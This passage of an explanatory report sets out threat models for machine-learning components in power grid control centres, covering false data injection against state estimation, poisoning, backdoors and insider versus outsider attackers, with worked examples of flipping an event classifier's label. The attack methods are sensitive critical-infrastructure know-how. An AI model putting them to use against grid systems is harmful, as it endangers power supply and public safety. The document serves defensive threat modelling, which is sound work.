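# Threat Models for Machine Learning in Power Grid Control Centres: Insiders, Outsiders and Leaked Models

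## Control centres, learned components and the vocabulary of attack

A power grid works only while generation and consumption stay in balance from one second to the next. Operators maintain that balance from a control centre, where they monitor and control a transmission or distribution grid. They cannot observe the grid directly, so they rely on readings from sensors at substations and power plants, and on programs that use those readings to estimate the grid's current state and forecast the hours ahead.

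Engineers used to write these programs entirely from circuit theory and operating rules. Some now contain a learned component, meaning any part of control-centre software whose behaviour was fitted to data, such as a forecaster, classifier or detector. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) traces proposals of this kind back to the 1970s and attributes the recent growth to better sensors and cheaper computing.

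A learned component can make errors by accident or because someone deliberately caused them. To plan for deliberate attacks, a defender needs a threat model, which is a stated set of assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. Much of the disagreement about machine learning in grids arises because some threat models describe a stranger working from public information, while others describe an employee of the firm that built the equipment.

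### From a sensor to a screen

At the substation where a transmission line ends, instrument transformers scale the line's current and voltage down to levels that electronics can handle. An intelligent electronic device, which is a microprocessor-based relay or meter, uses these signals to calculate the power flowing through the line, say 212 megawatts. A gateway collects this and the substation's other readings and sends them over the utility's communication network to a front-end processor, a control-centre computer that handles the protocols of many makes of field device. The readings then enter the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which stores and displays them and sends operators' commands back to the breakers.

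Phasor measurement units (PMUs) send data by a parallel route. These sensors report time-stamped voltage and current phasors (the size and angle of the alternating wave) many times a second, and a phasor data concentrator aligns the reports from many units by time stamp. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems* lists sub-second intervals for PMUs, seconds for SCADA and minutes for process-information archives.

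Raw readings have errors and gaps, so a transmission control room processes them with a suite of analysis programs called the energy management system. Kundur's *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid* adapts a diagram of this system from Abur and Expósito's textbook, with stages that include a topology processor, state estimation and contingency analysis. The topology processor uses breaker positions to determine which lines are connected. State estimation infers the grid's voltages and angles from the noisy measurements. Contingency analysis then checks whether the grid would survive the loss of a line or a generator, and operators may change a power plant's output based on the result.

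A learned component can join this chain almost anywhere. An event classifier may take PMU data directly, a stability model may take the estimated state, and a load forecaster may use the archive and a weather service outside the utility. The component's position determines which checks the data have passed before reaching it and where an attacker would need write access. Write access means the ability to alter measurements, training data, model weights or firmware, as distinct from the ability to read them.

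### Learned components in use and on trial

Forecasting is an established use of machine learning in control centres. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), lists the operator's machine learning tools. ERCOT manages 90% of the state's electric load and runs two learned forecasting tools, one for the state of charge of the batteries on its system and one for large flexible loads, which are big customers whose consumption can change quickly. Every hour, each tool updates its forecasts for the next two hours in five-minute steps, and for the next day and week in hourly steps. The tool averages the predictions of seven models, ranging from a single decision tree to support vector regression, and a neural network built for sequences adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Averaging reduces the effect of a fault in any one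 model but does much less against a fault in the input data, which the models presumably share.

ERCOT is also developing a detector for anomalies in market prices. Its staff traced most of these anomalies to erroneous input data in the program that dispatches power plants every few minutes. The current rule-based check is slow and error-prone, and some issues could go undetected for more than six months. If accidental errors in operational data can last that long, a threat model should not assume that anyone will quickly notice deliberate ones.

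Event classification means recognising what kind of disturbance a signal records. The trade magazine T&D World (2025) reports that Southern California Edison, a utility, has a system called AWARE that looks for subtle distortions in electrical waveforms, which may show that equipment is under stress before it fails. Security assessment means determining whether the grid would remain stable after a given fault. Engineers normally simulate the fault, which takes time, but a model trained on past simulations can quickly give an approximate answer. Zhang and colleagues point to iTesla, a project that built such a toolbox from decision trees for the European transmission system, and to a similar method validated on the Entergy system in New Orleans.

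There is less public evidence that control centres use machine learning to detect attacks. ERCOT's current tools include no learned attack detector. The closest item on its list of potential uses is software that would learn what is normal for each telemetry source and flag readings that do not fit.

Language models are the newest learned components in control centres. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, from the California grid operator CAISO, describes a pilot of OATI Genie, an assistant meant to cut the time engineers spend on repetitive validation and reporting. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a tool from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies that helps operators interpret SCADA alarms with a model running on the premises. By the summer of 2026, there was enough field experience for a panel at the main North American power engineering meeting, with speakers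 from CAISO, a national laboratory and the industry's research institute. The account of the panel, *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, was published by OATI, which sells Genie, so it is better evidence that deployments exist than that they work well.

Utilities do not always build these components themselves. CSDET's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, from a group at Idaho National Laboratory, describes an analysis of how vendors are incorporating AI into SCADA, energy management, outage management and distribution management products. A learned component may therefore arrive as a feature of software the utility already owns, trained by people outside the utility. Even a component built in-house changes what needs protecting. ERCOT notes that data not previously considered sensitive may need stronger security once a model uses them for critical operational decisions.

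### Tools that advise and tools that act

CAISO states that the AI's suggestions are advisory and that its operators make the final decision. An attacker who corrupts such a tool still has to get a wrong suggestion past a trained person. This is a real obstacle, but its size is hard to judge because an operator has little time to check in an emergency, and the tool exists partly to reduce checking.

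Tools at the other end take control actions themselves. Researchers have proposed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, for emergency control and voltage regulation. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), a task-force report for the power engineers' society IEEE PES, lists what an attack on each kind of application could cause, including unsafe or destabilising actions by autonomous control and incorrect recommendations from an operator's assistant.

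Many learned components fit neither description neatly. A demand forecast does not open breakers, but planners use it to decide which power plants to start and how much reserve to hold, often by feeding it straight into another program. Zografopoulos and colleagues give wrong scheduling and reserve planning as the consequence of an attack on forecasting. A detector that discards suspicious readings also acts, in a small way, because it changes the data that everything downstream depends on. It therefore helps to ask how many people and independent checks stand between a tool's output and a change in the physical grid.

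### State estimation and its blind spot

The best-known attack in this field targets state estimation and does not require machine learning. It led many researchers to turn to learned detectors.

Write the unknown state of the grid as a list x of n numbers, usually the voltage angles at the grid's nodes, which engineers call buses. Write the readings as a list z of m numbers, with more readings than unknowns. In the simplified "DC" model, which considers only real power and treats the equations as linear, the two are related by

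z = Hx + e

where e is the meters' errors and H is a table of m rows and n columns. The layout of the grid and the impedances of its lines fix the entries of H. The control centre computes the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, giving accurate meters more weight:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

Here W is a diagonal table with one entry per meter, the reciprocal of that meter's error variance.

The next step is bad data detection. The program multiplies the estimate x̂ by H to predict the meter readings, then subtracts the prediction from the actual readings z to get the residual, z − Hx̂. If the residual's length ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds a threshold τ, the program flags the readings as containing at least one bad value. Engineers choose τ according to the false-alarm rate they will tolerate. They can calculate it because, when meter errors are normally distributed and suitably scaled, the squared length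 follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom.

For example, suppose three equally accurate meters measure one unknown, x. The first two should read x and the third should read 2x. The actual readings are 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, so the best fit is about 1.02 and the residual has length 0.09, which is ordinary noise. If someone adds 0.5 to the first reading alone, the fit moves to 1.10 and the residual rises to 0.45, which exceeds any sensible threshold. If they instead add 0.5 to each of the first two readings and 1.0 to the third, the readings become 1.5, 1.6 and 3.0. The fit moves to 1.52 but the residual is still 0.09, so the test misses an error of half a unit in the estimate.

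Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this holds in general. Let the attacker add a list a to the readings, and choose it so that a = Hc for some non-zero list c. Then the estimate shifts by exactly c, and the residual does not move:

x̂_bad = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false readings match those the grid would produce in the state x + c, so comparing the readings with one another cannot expose the false ones. This attack, called false data injection, alters measurements to give the control centre a wrong but plausible picture of the grid. In simulations on a standard 300-bus test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker usually needed to control only 10 meters to force a chosen error into one state variable.

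The proof is sound, but it assumes an attacker who already has much of what an insider has. The attacker must know H, which means knowing the network's topology, line parameters and meter placement, and must have write access to the right meters or to their data in transit. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a longer journal version under the same title, emphasise how hard both are to obtain. The topology changes often, through planned maintenance and unexpected outages, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are inside protected substations. Experienced operators might also notice something wrong, and the DC model loses accuracy on large grids, which limits what an attack built on it could achieve there. The 2011 version describes as "plausible" two attack scenarios that the 2009 paper called "realistic".

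The result also gave a reason to use learned detectors. A residual test checks one snapshot at a time, whereas a model trained on months of operation might flag a snapshot that is internally consistent but unusual for that grid on a weekday morning. The attacker then has to know about and evade the detector as well as the residual test.

### Names for attacks and attackers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, most recently in *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). Its main terms apply to power grids with little change.

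An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. For example, an attacker might alter PMU data during a line fault so that an event classifier reports a routine switching operation. The attack doesn't change the model, so it works correctly again when its input is clean.

In a poisoning attack the attacker alters the training data, so that the trained model is wrong. Someone might edit the archive of past demand so that the next version of a load forecaster underestimates winter evenings. Zhang and colleagues name several openings for this: contaminating data as sensors collect them, flipping the labels that tell a classifier what each example is, or breaking into the server that stores the data. They also write the attacker's problem as one optimisation nested inside another:

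choose D_p to maximise L(D_t, θ*), where θ* minimises h(D_tr ∪ D_p)

D_p is the poisoned data, D_tr is the clean training data and h is the developer's training objective. In the inner line, the developer trains the model as usual and arrives at parameters θ*. In the outer line, the attacker chooses the D_p that makes the resulting model perform worst, as measured by L, on the data that matter, D_t. Poisoning is hard to spot from inside a development team because nobody on the defending side does anything unusual.

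A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. For example, an attack detector could pass every acceptance test but report "normal" whenever three particular readings are in a certain ratio. Anyone who can poison the training data or edit the model before delivery can plant one. Ordinary testing is a poor defence because a test set will almost never contain the trigger.

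Attackers also differ in how much they know about the learned component, and the usual scale has three levels. A load forecaster can illustrate all three.

| Level | What the attacker knows | Example for a load forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The learned component in full | An engineer with a copy of the model file and its input specification |
| Gray-box | Part of it | A reader of the product manual, who knows the type of model and its inputs but not its fitted weights |
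| Black-box | Only its outputs, or nothing | Someone who compares the operator's published forecasts with actual demand |

An attacker short of white-box knowledge may build a surrogate model, an imitation of the target, and prepare the attack on that.

This scale leaves out knowledge of the grid, so papers that report only "white-box" or "black-box" can mislead. A protection engineer may know every line parameter in a region but not how the new detector works, while a contractor who trained the detector may know all its weights but not the grid's layout. The a = Hc attack requires the engineer's kind of knowledge, and getting past a learned detector as well may require the contractor's.

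An insider has authorised access to the utility's systems, equipment or information, such as a control-room engineer who can change which measurements the estimator uses. The term includes supplier insiders, who work for a device manufacturer, software vendor or integrator, for example as a firmware developer at a relay maker. An outsider has no authorised access and must break in, eavesdrop, query or use public information, like a criminal group that gets into a substation gateway with a stolen password.

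The distinction between insiders and outsiders corresponds only loosely to the one between white-box and black-box attackers. A purchasing officer is an insider who may never have opened a model file, while an outsider who steals that file gains white-box knowledge. Kerckhoffs's principle requires designers to assume from the start that attackers have such knowledge.

### Why a grid input is not an image

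Most of the methods in this literature come from research on image classifiers, where a faint change to the pixels can make a model label a panda as another animal. An attacker can change any pixel independently, and the change only has to escape human notice. Zhang and colleagues stress that power systems have other checks on abnormal changes besides human eyes.

The power flowing into a bus must equal the power flowing out, so a false value on one line contradicts the values on its neighbours. Bad data detection looks for such contradictions. Zografopoulos and colleagues reproduce a comparison that applies the standard fast gradient sign method to an image classifier and to a learned detector of false data injection. The method nudges every input value slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. The attack's success rate rises quickly against the image classifier while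 the picture hardly changes, but it stays low against the grid detector as the nudges grow. The residual used in bad data detection passes the alarm threshold before the attack on the grid detector becomes effective.

That finding is stronger evidence against careless attacks than against evasion in general. Zografopoulos and colleagues also describe attacks that start from false data already consistent with the physics and keep it consistent while misleading the learned detector too. These attacks succeed, but the more reliably the altered data get past the detector, the less of the intended error in the grid state generally survives. An attacker targeting an image classifier doesn't face this trade-off, because fooling the classifier is the whole aim.

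Time also constrains the attacker because a SCADA reading, unlike a standalone photograph, can be compared with one taken a few seconds earlier. Regional demand does not fall by a third between two scans unless something large has tripped, which would show in breaker positions and frequency. An attacker who wants a large error without a visible jump has to build it up gradually and maintain the deception while the true state of the grid changes. Components that classify faults have less of this protection because real signals do jump during a fault.

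Grid measurements are also more dispersed than the pixels of an image, which all arrive in one file. They come from meters at many sites, behind separate fences and on separate communication links. In the algebra of Liu and colleagues, the attacker's list a must be zero for every meter out of reach, and if the attacker controls few enough meters, there may be no non-zero a = Hc. Even an attack that needs only ten meters out of 1,122 requires write access to those particular ten, which would be hard for one person to get. This problem does not arise for someone who can alter the data once they have all reached the control centre, or the firmware of a meter model that the utility has installed everywhere.

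These constraints most strongly protect models that use the same measurements as the state estimator. A demand forecaster that uses temperatures, calendar dates and past consumption has no equivalent of H, and no residual test checks its inputs. The constraints also do not limit an attacker who edits the training archive or the model's weights and leaves the live measurements alone.

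## How a threat model is built, element by element

A threat model for a learned component has seven elements: the asset at stake, the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources, the timing of the attack, and the constraints the attacker must respect. To illustrate them, suppose a control centre has a classifier that uses PMU data to label each sudden grid disturbance for operators as a loss of load or a loss of generation. The grid's frequency falls when a large power plant trips, because consumption then exceeds supply, and rises when a steelworks disconnects, because supply then exceeds consumption. Operators need more generation in the first case and less in the second, so a swapped label could lead them to make the disturbance worse.

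### From asset to constraints

The asset is whatever the defender stands to lose. For the event classifier, it could be a correct label in the first minute after a disturbance, the archive of past disturbances used in training, or the file of fitted weights. If the archive is the asset, copying it does harm even though every label stays correct.

The goal is what the attacker wants to happen to the asset. The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) divides goals into three groups. An availability attack makes the classifier late or silent, an integrity attack makes it wrong, and a privacy attack extracts its weights or training data. *Threat analysis and adversarial model for Smart Grids* (Sande-Ríos, Canal-Sánchez et al., 2024) separates the goal from the motivation behind it. A ransomware gang wants money and pursues it by disrupting service. Defenders can seldom observe a motivation, but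 thinking about it helps them rule out goals. A customer who tampers with a meter to cut an electricity bill has no reason to attack an event classifier.

An attacker's knowledge includes what they know about the learned component and what they know about the grid. Sande-Ríos and colleagues list three sources of grid knowledge: public standards and official documents, contact with equipment in the field, and insider knowledge. Public documents usually describe a grid only in outline, and governments treat much of the topology as confidential, so an attacker who relies on these documents has large gaps to fill. Naming the source makes an assumption easier to check. If a threat model attributes the attacker's knowledge of the topology to public documents, for example, a defender can look up whether the transmission operator publishes a planning map and how detailed it is.

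Access means what the attacker can reach, whether to read or to write. Sande-Ríos and colleagues sorted 203 published vulnerabilities in 50 grid and industrial-control products by what an intruder could do with each. They found 53 that would permit eavesdropping and almost as many, 47, that would permit command injection, which means making a device carry out unauthorised commands. The count does not measure how many utilities have left those flaws open.

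Resources are the money, skilled people, equipment and computing power the attacker can use. Insiders often need few of their own, because their employer already pays for the tools and training.

Timing covers both when the attacker acts and how long the attack can take. The NIST taxonomy distinguishes the training stage from the deployment stage. An attacker may have months to corrupt the event classifier's training archive, but altering live PMU data requires acting within seconds of a disturbance that the attacker may not have caused and could not have predicted.

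The last element is the list of constraints. Zhang and colleagues give four for attacks on learned components in power grids. The false data must get past human inspection and bad data detection. The attacker must finish the calculation in time to use the result. The data must obey the laws of physics and the limits of the equipment. The attack must also affect how the grid operates, because fooling a model achieves little if its output changes nothing.

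Zhang and colleagues also quantify the effect of such constraints as the share of test cases in which no change to the input can both fool the model and satisfy every constraint. Adding a constraint cannot lower that share, so an analyst can make a weak defence look strong by adding constraints that no real attacker would face. A constraint belongs in the threat model only if something in the control centre enforces it. Power balance, for example, restricts an attacker only if a program checks for it before the data reach the classifier.

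### Three frameworks and their gaps

*Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security* (Zografopoulos, Ospina and colleagues, 2021) offers the most detailed framework for grids. It adds a description of the attacker to MITRE's ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques used against industrial control systems. The paper adds this because protection engineers design for accidental faults, which usually show up in the measurements, whereas an attacker can alter those measurements consistently so that nothing looks wrong.

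Their adversary model has four dimensions:

- Knowledge is strong, limited or oblivious, which they equate with white-box, gray-box and black-box.
- Access depends on possession. Some attacks require physical contact with the device, while others work from nearby or over a network.
- Specificity describes the goal. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong output, while a non-targeted attack succeeds with any wrong output.
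- Resources come in two classes. Class I attackers lack the money, equipment or privileges to carry out any attack undetected. Class II attackers, who range from funded individuals to states, have large budgets and substantial privileges.

A separate attack model describes the attack itself, including which device the attacker targets, what technique they use, and whether the attack can succeed more than once before someone detects it.

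Some of these dimensions fit learned components poorly. Specificity makes no difference to the event classifier because, with two labels, it can be wrong in only one way for any given event, though specificity would matter for a classifier with ten labels. The resource classes have no obvious place for a junior engineer with no budget and extensive privileges. Class I is also circular, since it is defined to include only attackers who cannot succeed undetected.

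A more serious problem with the knowledge scale is that a power engineer and a machine-learning researcher could both write "white-box attack" and mean different attackers. In machine learning, the term refers to knowledge of the learned model. Zografopoulos and colleagues apply it to the grid model and its real-time measurements, and the attacker at the top of their scale knows the model's characteristics, the details of the algorithms and every measurement.

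Sande-Ríos and colleagues classify attackers by role: state-sponsored attacker, cyber-terrorist, cyber-criminal, script-kiddie (an unskilled attacker seeking notoriety), sabotaging insider and fraudulent customer. They point out that the insider can overlap with the others, because a state may coerce or bribe an employee. Their insider works inside the grid company, and the list has no role for someone at a supplier. They mention forecasting algorithms as a possible target, but their model leaves out what an attacker knows about such an algorithm.

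The NIST taxonomy, by contrast, lists six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs to the finished model and the source code; the ability to query the model; and a "label limit", which records whether the attacker can also change the labels on training examples. These distinctions are useful in a utility, where a field technician, for example, might be able to distort the recorded waveforms of past disturbances but not change the engineers' notes on what each disturbance was. But the taxonomy covers machine learning in general, so it leaves out grid knowledge.

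| Element | Zografopoulos and colleagues, 2021 | Sande-Ríos and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Devices, from field controllers to data archives | Six domains of the grid, plus its people | The learned model and its data |
| Goal | Targeted or non-targeted | Five motivations and five goals | Availability, integrity or privacy |
| Knowledge of the learned component | Part of one general scale | No separate entry | Its own scale |
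| Grid knowledge | Part of the same scale | Three sources | No separate entry |
| Access | With or without physical possession | Physical or remote, then movement through the network | Six capabilities |
| Resources | Two classes | Implied by the role | No separate entry |
| Timing | Single or repeated attacks | Ability to persist undetected | Training or deployment |
| Physical constraints | No separate entry | No separate entry | No separate entry |

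A defender can combine the three, taking capabilities from NIST, sources of grid knowledge from Sande-Ríos and colleagues, and devices and techniques from the 2021 framework. The physical constraints have to come from the power-systems literature. Zhang and colleagues, for example, list four.

### Three assumptions that papers often grant together

Knowledge of the model, knowledge of the grid and write access are separate assumptions. The contractor who knows a classifier's weights and the engineer who knows the line parameters are usually different people, and neither necessarily has write access. A technician who recalibrates PMUs can change their readings but may know little about the classifier or the grid. To have all three, an attacker would need to combine these people's knowledge and access or break into several systems.

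Each type of attacker knowledge or access also calls for a different defence. Encrypting the model file protects knowledge of the model, restricting network diagrams protects knowledge of the grid, and authenticating measurements limits write access. If a study assumes the attacker has all three, a utility cannot tell from it which defence would have stopped the attack.

The three are not fully independent, since an attacker who has one can sometimes obtain another. Zhang and colleagues describe false data injection attacks that need network information only for the region under attack, and "blind" attacks that infer the missing information from observed measurements and come close to escaping detection. An attacker can thus gain grid knowledge by reading measurements for long enough. The attackers behind the 2015 Ukrainian blackout had spent about six months inside the networks, and Sande-Ríos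 and colleagues credit them with insider knowledge. But obtaining one from another takes time and continued access, which gives the defender chances to notice. A threat model can include these steps if it states what the attacker starts with and how they obtain the rest.

Knowledge and write access also give an attacker different abilities. The NIST taxonomy notes that an attacker who cannot modify the data, code or parameters may still need to see them to mount stronger white-box attacks. Knowledge lets an attacker choose a better alteration, but someone with write access still has to make it.

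It is reasonable to assume an attacker with full knowledge and broad write access when testing a defence, because a defence that holds against that attacker also holds against any attacker with the same goal and less knowledge and access. Zhang and colleagues defend white-box tests on these grounds, as a way to find the worst case and the smallest disturbance that a model can't tolerate. But an attack that succeeds under these assumptions doesn't show that an attacker with less knowledge or access could succeed.

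### What published studies assume

In most of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed in 2023, the attacker has full knowledge of the power system and of the model's inputs. They cite eleven such studies and four that limit the attacker. In their 2021 framework, Zografopoulos and colleagues write that researchers studying grid attacks in general often assume perfect knowledge of the topology, the line parameters and the placement of the sensors. They consider this unrealistic because grids are large and dispersed, utilities restrict access to monitoring and control functions, and the data an attacker collects contains errors. According to Zhang and colleagues, some authors also assume by default that an attacker has write access to any input and can corrupt it, as if it were an image.

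Two papers from 2026 are more explicit, although two are too few to show that the habit has changed. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (Falas, Asprou and colleagues, 2026) tests a neural network that performs state estimation on a standard 118-bus test grid. The attacker can alter some of the measurements as they travel across the utility's wide-area network, and knows or closely approximates the grid's topology and line parameters. The paper calls this attacker "model-aware", meaning aware of the grid model. The attacker searches for the largest distortion of the grid state within a zone of at most 20 buses and does not use the neural network's weights.

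The constraints are unusually detailed. The mismatch at each bus must stay below 95% of the largest value seen in normal operation, and the power that the zone exchanges with the rest of the grid can change only slightly. The network trained only on clean data and adjusted the balance between fitting the examples and obeying the physics as it learned. Its average error under attack was 55% lower than that of a version with a fixed balance. This result supports a claim about attackers who know the grid, but not about those who also have the network's weights and design the false data around them.

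The attack calculation implicitly assumes that the attacker knows the true state of the grid at that moment. A real attacker would have to read or infer live data from across the zone, as well as alter some of it, and finish the calculation before the data went out of date.

Falas and colleagues also tried a stricter version in which the mismatches had to follow their normal pattern closely. The neural network's average error rose by 71%, even though the attacker had less freedom. This is probably because the attack targets the grid state and affects the neural network only as a side effect, which doesn't necessarily shrink when the attacker's limits tighten. Defenders should therefore test several sets of constraints, including ones that look easier to defend against.

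In *AdaptoNet*, Elias, Rogers and colleagues (2026) assume a different kind of attacker against a line-outage detector. This attacker blocks every measurement from one region and trips a single line inside it, which requires little knowledge of the grid beyond which substations are close together. Blocking measurements from a tenth of the buses cut an existing detector's F1 score, which combines missed outages and false alarms, from between 89% and 99% to below 12%. The threat model does not specify what the attacker knows about the detector, but the attack is so simple that it hardly depends on that knowledge.

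Elias and colleagues describe the attack as low-capability, which is true of the knowledge it requires but doubtful of the access. To trip a line remotely, an attacker must command a device at a substation, and that ability already gives more direct power over the grid than the ability to falsify a reading. The evaluation also assumes that operators know exactly which measurements the attacker has blocked. This is plausible when measurements stop arriving, but much less so when the attacker replaces them with old data.

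The two papers also differ on how hard it is to falsify measurements convincingly. Elias and colleagues chose blocking because they consider it computationally prohibitive to produce false values that conform to power-system physics. Falas and colleagues calculated such values for roughly 22,000 snapshots. However, their attacker has an accurate network model and no deadline, and does not also have to hide a line outage. Whether an attacker could do this in the seconds between two scans of a real grid depends on timing, which neither threat model specifies.

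### The event classifier, worked through

A simplified version of the event classifier shows how the three assumptions interact. Suppose 40 PMUs each report how far the frequency is from its normal value, and the classifier computes a weighted average of the reports:

s = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₄₀f₄₀

Here fᵢ is the deviation that PMU i reports, in hertz (Hz). The weights wᵢ come from training, are all positive and add up to 1. The classifier reports a loss of generation if s is negative and a loss of load if s is positive.

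Let A be the set of PMUs whose reports the attacker can alter, and let δ be the largest change to any one report that would escape notice. The attacker can then move s by at most

δ × (the sum of wᵢ over the PMUs in A)

and the label flips only if this exceeds the distance from s to zero. Each assumption has its own place in the formula. Write access determines A. Grid knowledge affects δ, because someone who knows how frequency normally varies between sites can push a report further without arousing suspicion. Knowledge of the model reveals the weights, and so which PMUs are worth reaching.

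Suppose a power plant trips, so every PMU reports −0.05 Hz and s is −0.05, and let δ be 0.1 Hz. The attacker needs PMUs that carry more than half of the total weight. If the weights are equal, that means 21 of the 40. If five PMUs carry 12% each, those five are enough, but only someone who knows the weights can identify them.

The table gives every element for two attackers, assuming equal weights. The insider is an engineer at the software vendor who trains the classifier and prepares its releases. The outsider has broken into the communication link from one substation.

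| Element | Insider at the vendor | Outsider on one link |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | A correct label in the first minute after a disturbance | The same |
| Goal | "Loss of load" when the grid has lost generation | The same |
| Knowledge of the model | White-box: weights, code and training data | Black-box: knows only that the classifier exists |
| Grid knowledge | PMU locations and past disturbances, but not the current topology | Public maps and the traffic of one substation |
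| Read access | The training archive, but no live data | Live data from one PMU |
| Write access | Training data and weights before delivery | Live data from one PMU |
| Resources | Working hours and the employer's tools | A small skilled team |
| Timing | Months before delivery, with no effect until a real disturbance | Seconds, during a real disturbance |
| Constraints | The release must pass the utility's acceptance tests | The altered report may move by at most 0.1 Hz |
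| Conclusion | Could cause the wrong label without touching a live measurement | Fails: moves s by 0.0025 Hz when it needs more than 0.05 |

Another obstacle for both attackers is the control room's own frequency display, which would show a fall while the classifier reported a loss of load. The wrong label is most dangerous where another program acts on it before a person checks it against the display.

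The insider's position also has a weakness. A model that erred at every loss of generation would fail the acceptance tests, so the engineer would want a backdoor. According to the NIST taxonomy, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the finished model's inputs, because the trigger has to appear in the input. This engineer cannot write to live PMU data, so the trigger would have to be something that occurs on the grid anyway, or the engineer would need an accomplice.

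A defender can find the assumption that matters most by changing one cell at a time. Giving the outsider the model file makes no difference if the weights are equal. Even if the weights are uneven and the outsider's PMU carries 12%, s moves by only 0.012 Hz. Better grid knowledge might raise δ, but with one PMU of equal weight, δ would have to exceed 2 Hz, and a report that far from all the others would stand out immediately.

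The conclusion reverses if the outsider has write access to the phasor data concentrator, where the 40 streams come together. The outsider could then shift every report by slightly more than 0.05 Hz, about half of what δ allows, and the reports would still agree with one another. Because the weights add up to 1, the outsider would not need to know them. Write access also decides the insider's case. If a second team retrained the classifier from an archive that the engineer could not edit, and the utility installed that version, the engineer would still have full knowledge of the model but no means of attack.

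The arithmetic depends on the simple averaging rule. A neural network may react much more sharply to a few inputs. In that case, knowing the weights would help an attacker more than it does here, and a defender would have to measure the effect by experiment. Zhang and colleagues list two studies of attacks on trained classifiers of grid events.

### Scope without probability

A completed threat model defines which attacks a security claim covers. The vendor of the simplified classifier could claim that nobody who controls 20 or fewer PMUs and can shift each reading by at most 0.1 Hz can change the label in this scenario, and a utility could test that. The claim would not cover an attack by the vendor's own engineer, who uses another route.

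A threat model does not give the probability that anyone will attack. Zografopoulos and colleagues make the gap visible in their formula for risk:

Risk = Threat Probability × Damage

They calculate damage by giving each of four objectives a priority from 1 to 4, multiplying it by the attack's impact on that objective, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and adding the results. In their example, an attack has a low impact on people's safety (4 × 1), a high impact on continuous service (3 × 3), a high impact on profit (2 × 3) and a medium impact on equipment and legal liability (1 × 2). The total is 21 out of a possible 30.

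The probability must account for the details of the attacker and the attack, and for how likely the threat is to materialise in that particular system. The threat model supplies only the details. It can justify ranking a skilled, well-funded attacker above a poorly equipped one, but it doesn't show how many vendor engineers would ever sabotage their own product. With the same table, a damage score of 21 becomes a risk of 0.21 if the analyst puts the yearly probability at 1%, or 2.1 at 10%. The analyst has to get the probability from incident records or from people who know the organisation, and can estimate it only for attackers whom somebody thought to include in the model.

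## What manufacturers, procurement staff and outsiders can each see and change

To estimate how likely an attack is, a defender needs to know how many people have the access it requires. Access depends on where people work and when they act. The vendor's engineer in the event-classifier example could edit the weights for months before delivery, but might lose that access on the day the utility installs the model, which is when a control-room engineer gains access.

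Most of the people around a learned component hold one of five positions, and everyone else is an outsider. Staff of a device manufacturer write firmware (the built-in software of a meter or relay) and calibrate sensors. Staff of a software vendor train models, and staff of an integrator combine several suppliers' products into a working system. Inside the utility, procurement staff buy these products and control-centre staff use them.

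### Attackers without an employer

Most research on learned components in grids describes attackers by what they know and leaves out where they work. *An Adversarial Approach to Evaluating the Robustness of Event Identification Models* (Bahwal, Kosut and Sankar, 2024) studies an event classifier with the same two labels as the one in the example. It defines two attackers who can read every measurement but alter those from only some PMUs. One knows the classifier's parameters, while the other has only historical data from the same network. Either description could fit a control-room engineer, a vendor's support technician or an intruder. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) also defines its attackers by goal, capability and knowledge. One of its attacks flips up to 20% of the training labels at random, which requires no knowledge but does require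 write access to the labels.

Papers that specify the attacker's position mostly use the general word "insider". Zhang and colleagues write that a white-box attacker is usually a malicious insider who can eavesdrop on network traffic and break into databases. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-based Energy Theft Detection in AMI* (2020) also gives insiders white-box access, but it treats a customer who tampers with a meter as a black-box attacker, because a utility would normally keep its theft detector on a separate, isolated server. *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (2021) instead justifies a white-box attacker by citing the considerable resources behind nationwide attacks, such as the one on Ukraine's grid in 2015. A utility would watch for a state and an employee in different places, though both may obtain the model's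 weights.

Equating insiders with white-box attackers overstates what most employees can see. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) criticises a study in which hospital staff attack a learned detector of suspicious access to records. An ordinary employee would have to request access to the detector, itself an unusual event, and then send it many spurious queries without anyone noticing. Staff outside the IT department would also be unlikely to see the complete access logs. When the attacker had only a partial view, the attack's success rate fell from 77% to 70% for the access the attacker wanted, and from 100% to 25% for the "covering" accesses that apparently disguise it. The same objection applies to most staff in a control room.

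Suppliers appear in threat models mainly outside the power sector, in work on computer chips and image classifiers. The closest example for grids is *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), whose attacker has access to the training data or the supply chain, knows part of the system and can take some part in training. The paper does not specify which supplier the attacker works for. No published threat model for a grid's learned component appears to name a utility's procurement staff, so much of the comparison below is inferred from the ordinary work of each position.

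### From specification to retirement

Suppose a utility decides to buy the event classifier together with new PMUs. Control-centre engineers describe what they need, and procurement staff turn this into a specification for suppliers. The specification lists the input data, the required accuracy and the connections to existing systems, so anyone who reads it has gray-box knowledge of the classifier before it exists. Procurement staff can also create future access, for example by including a clause that requires remote vendor support, which opens a connection that may last for years.

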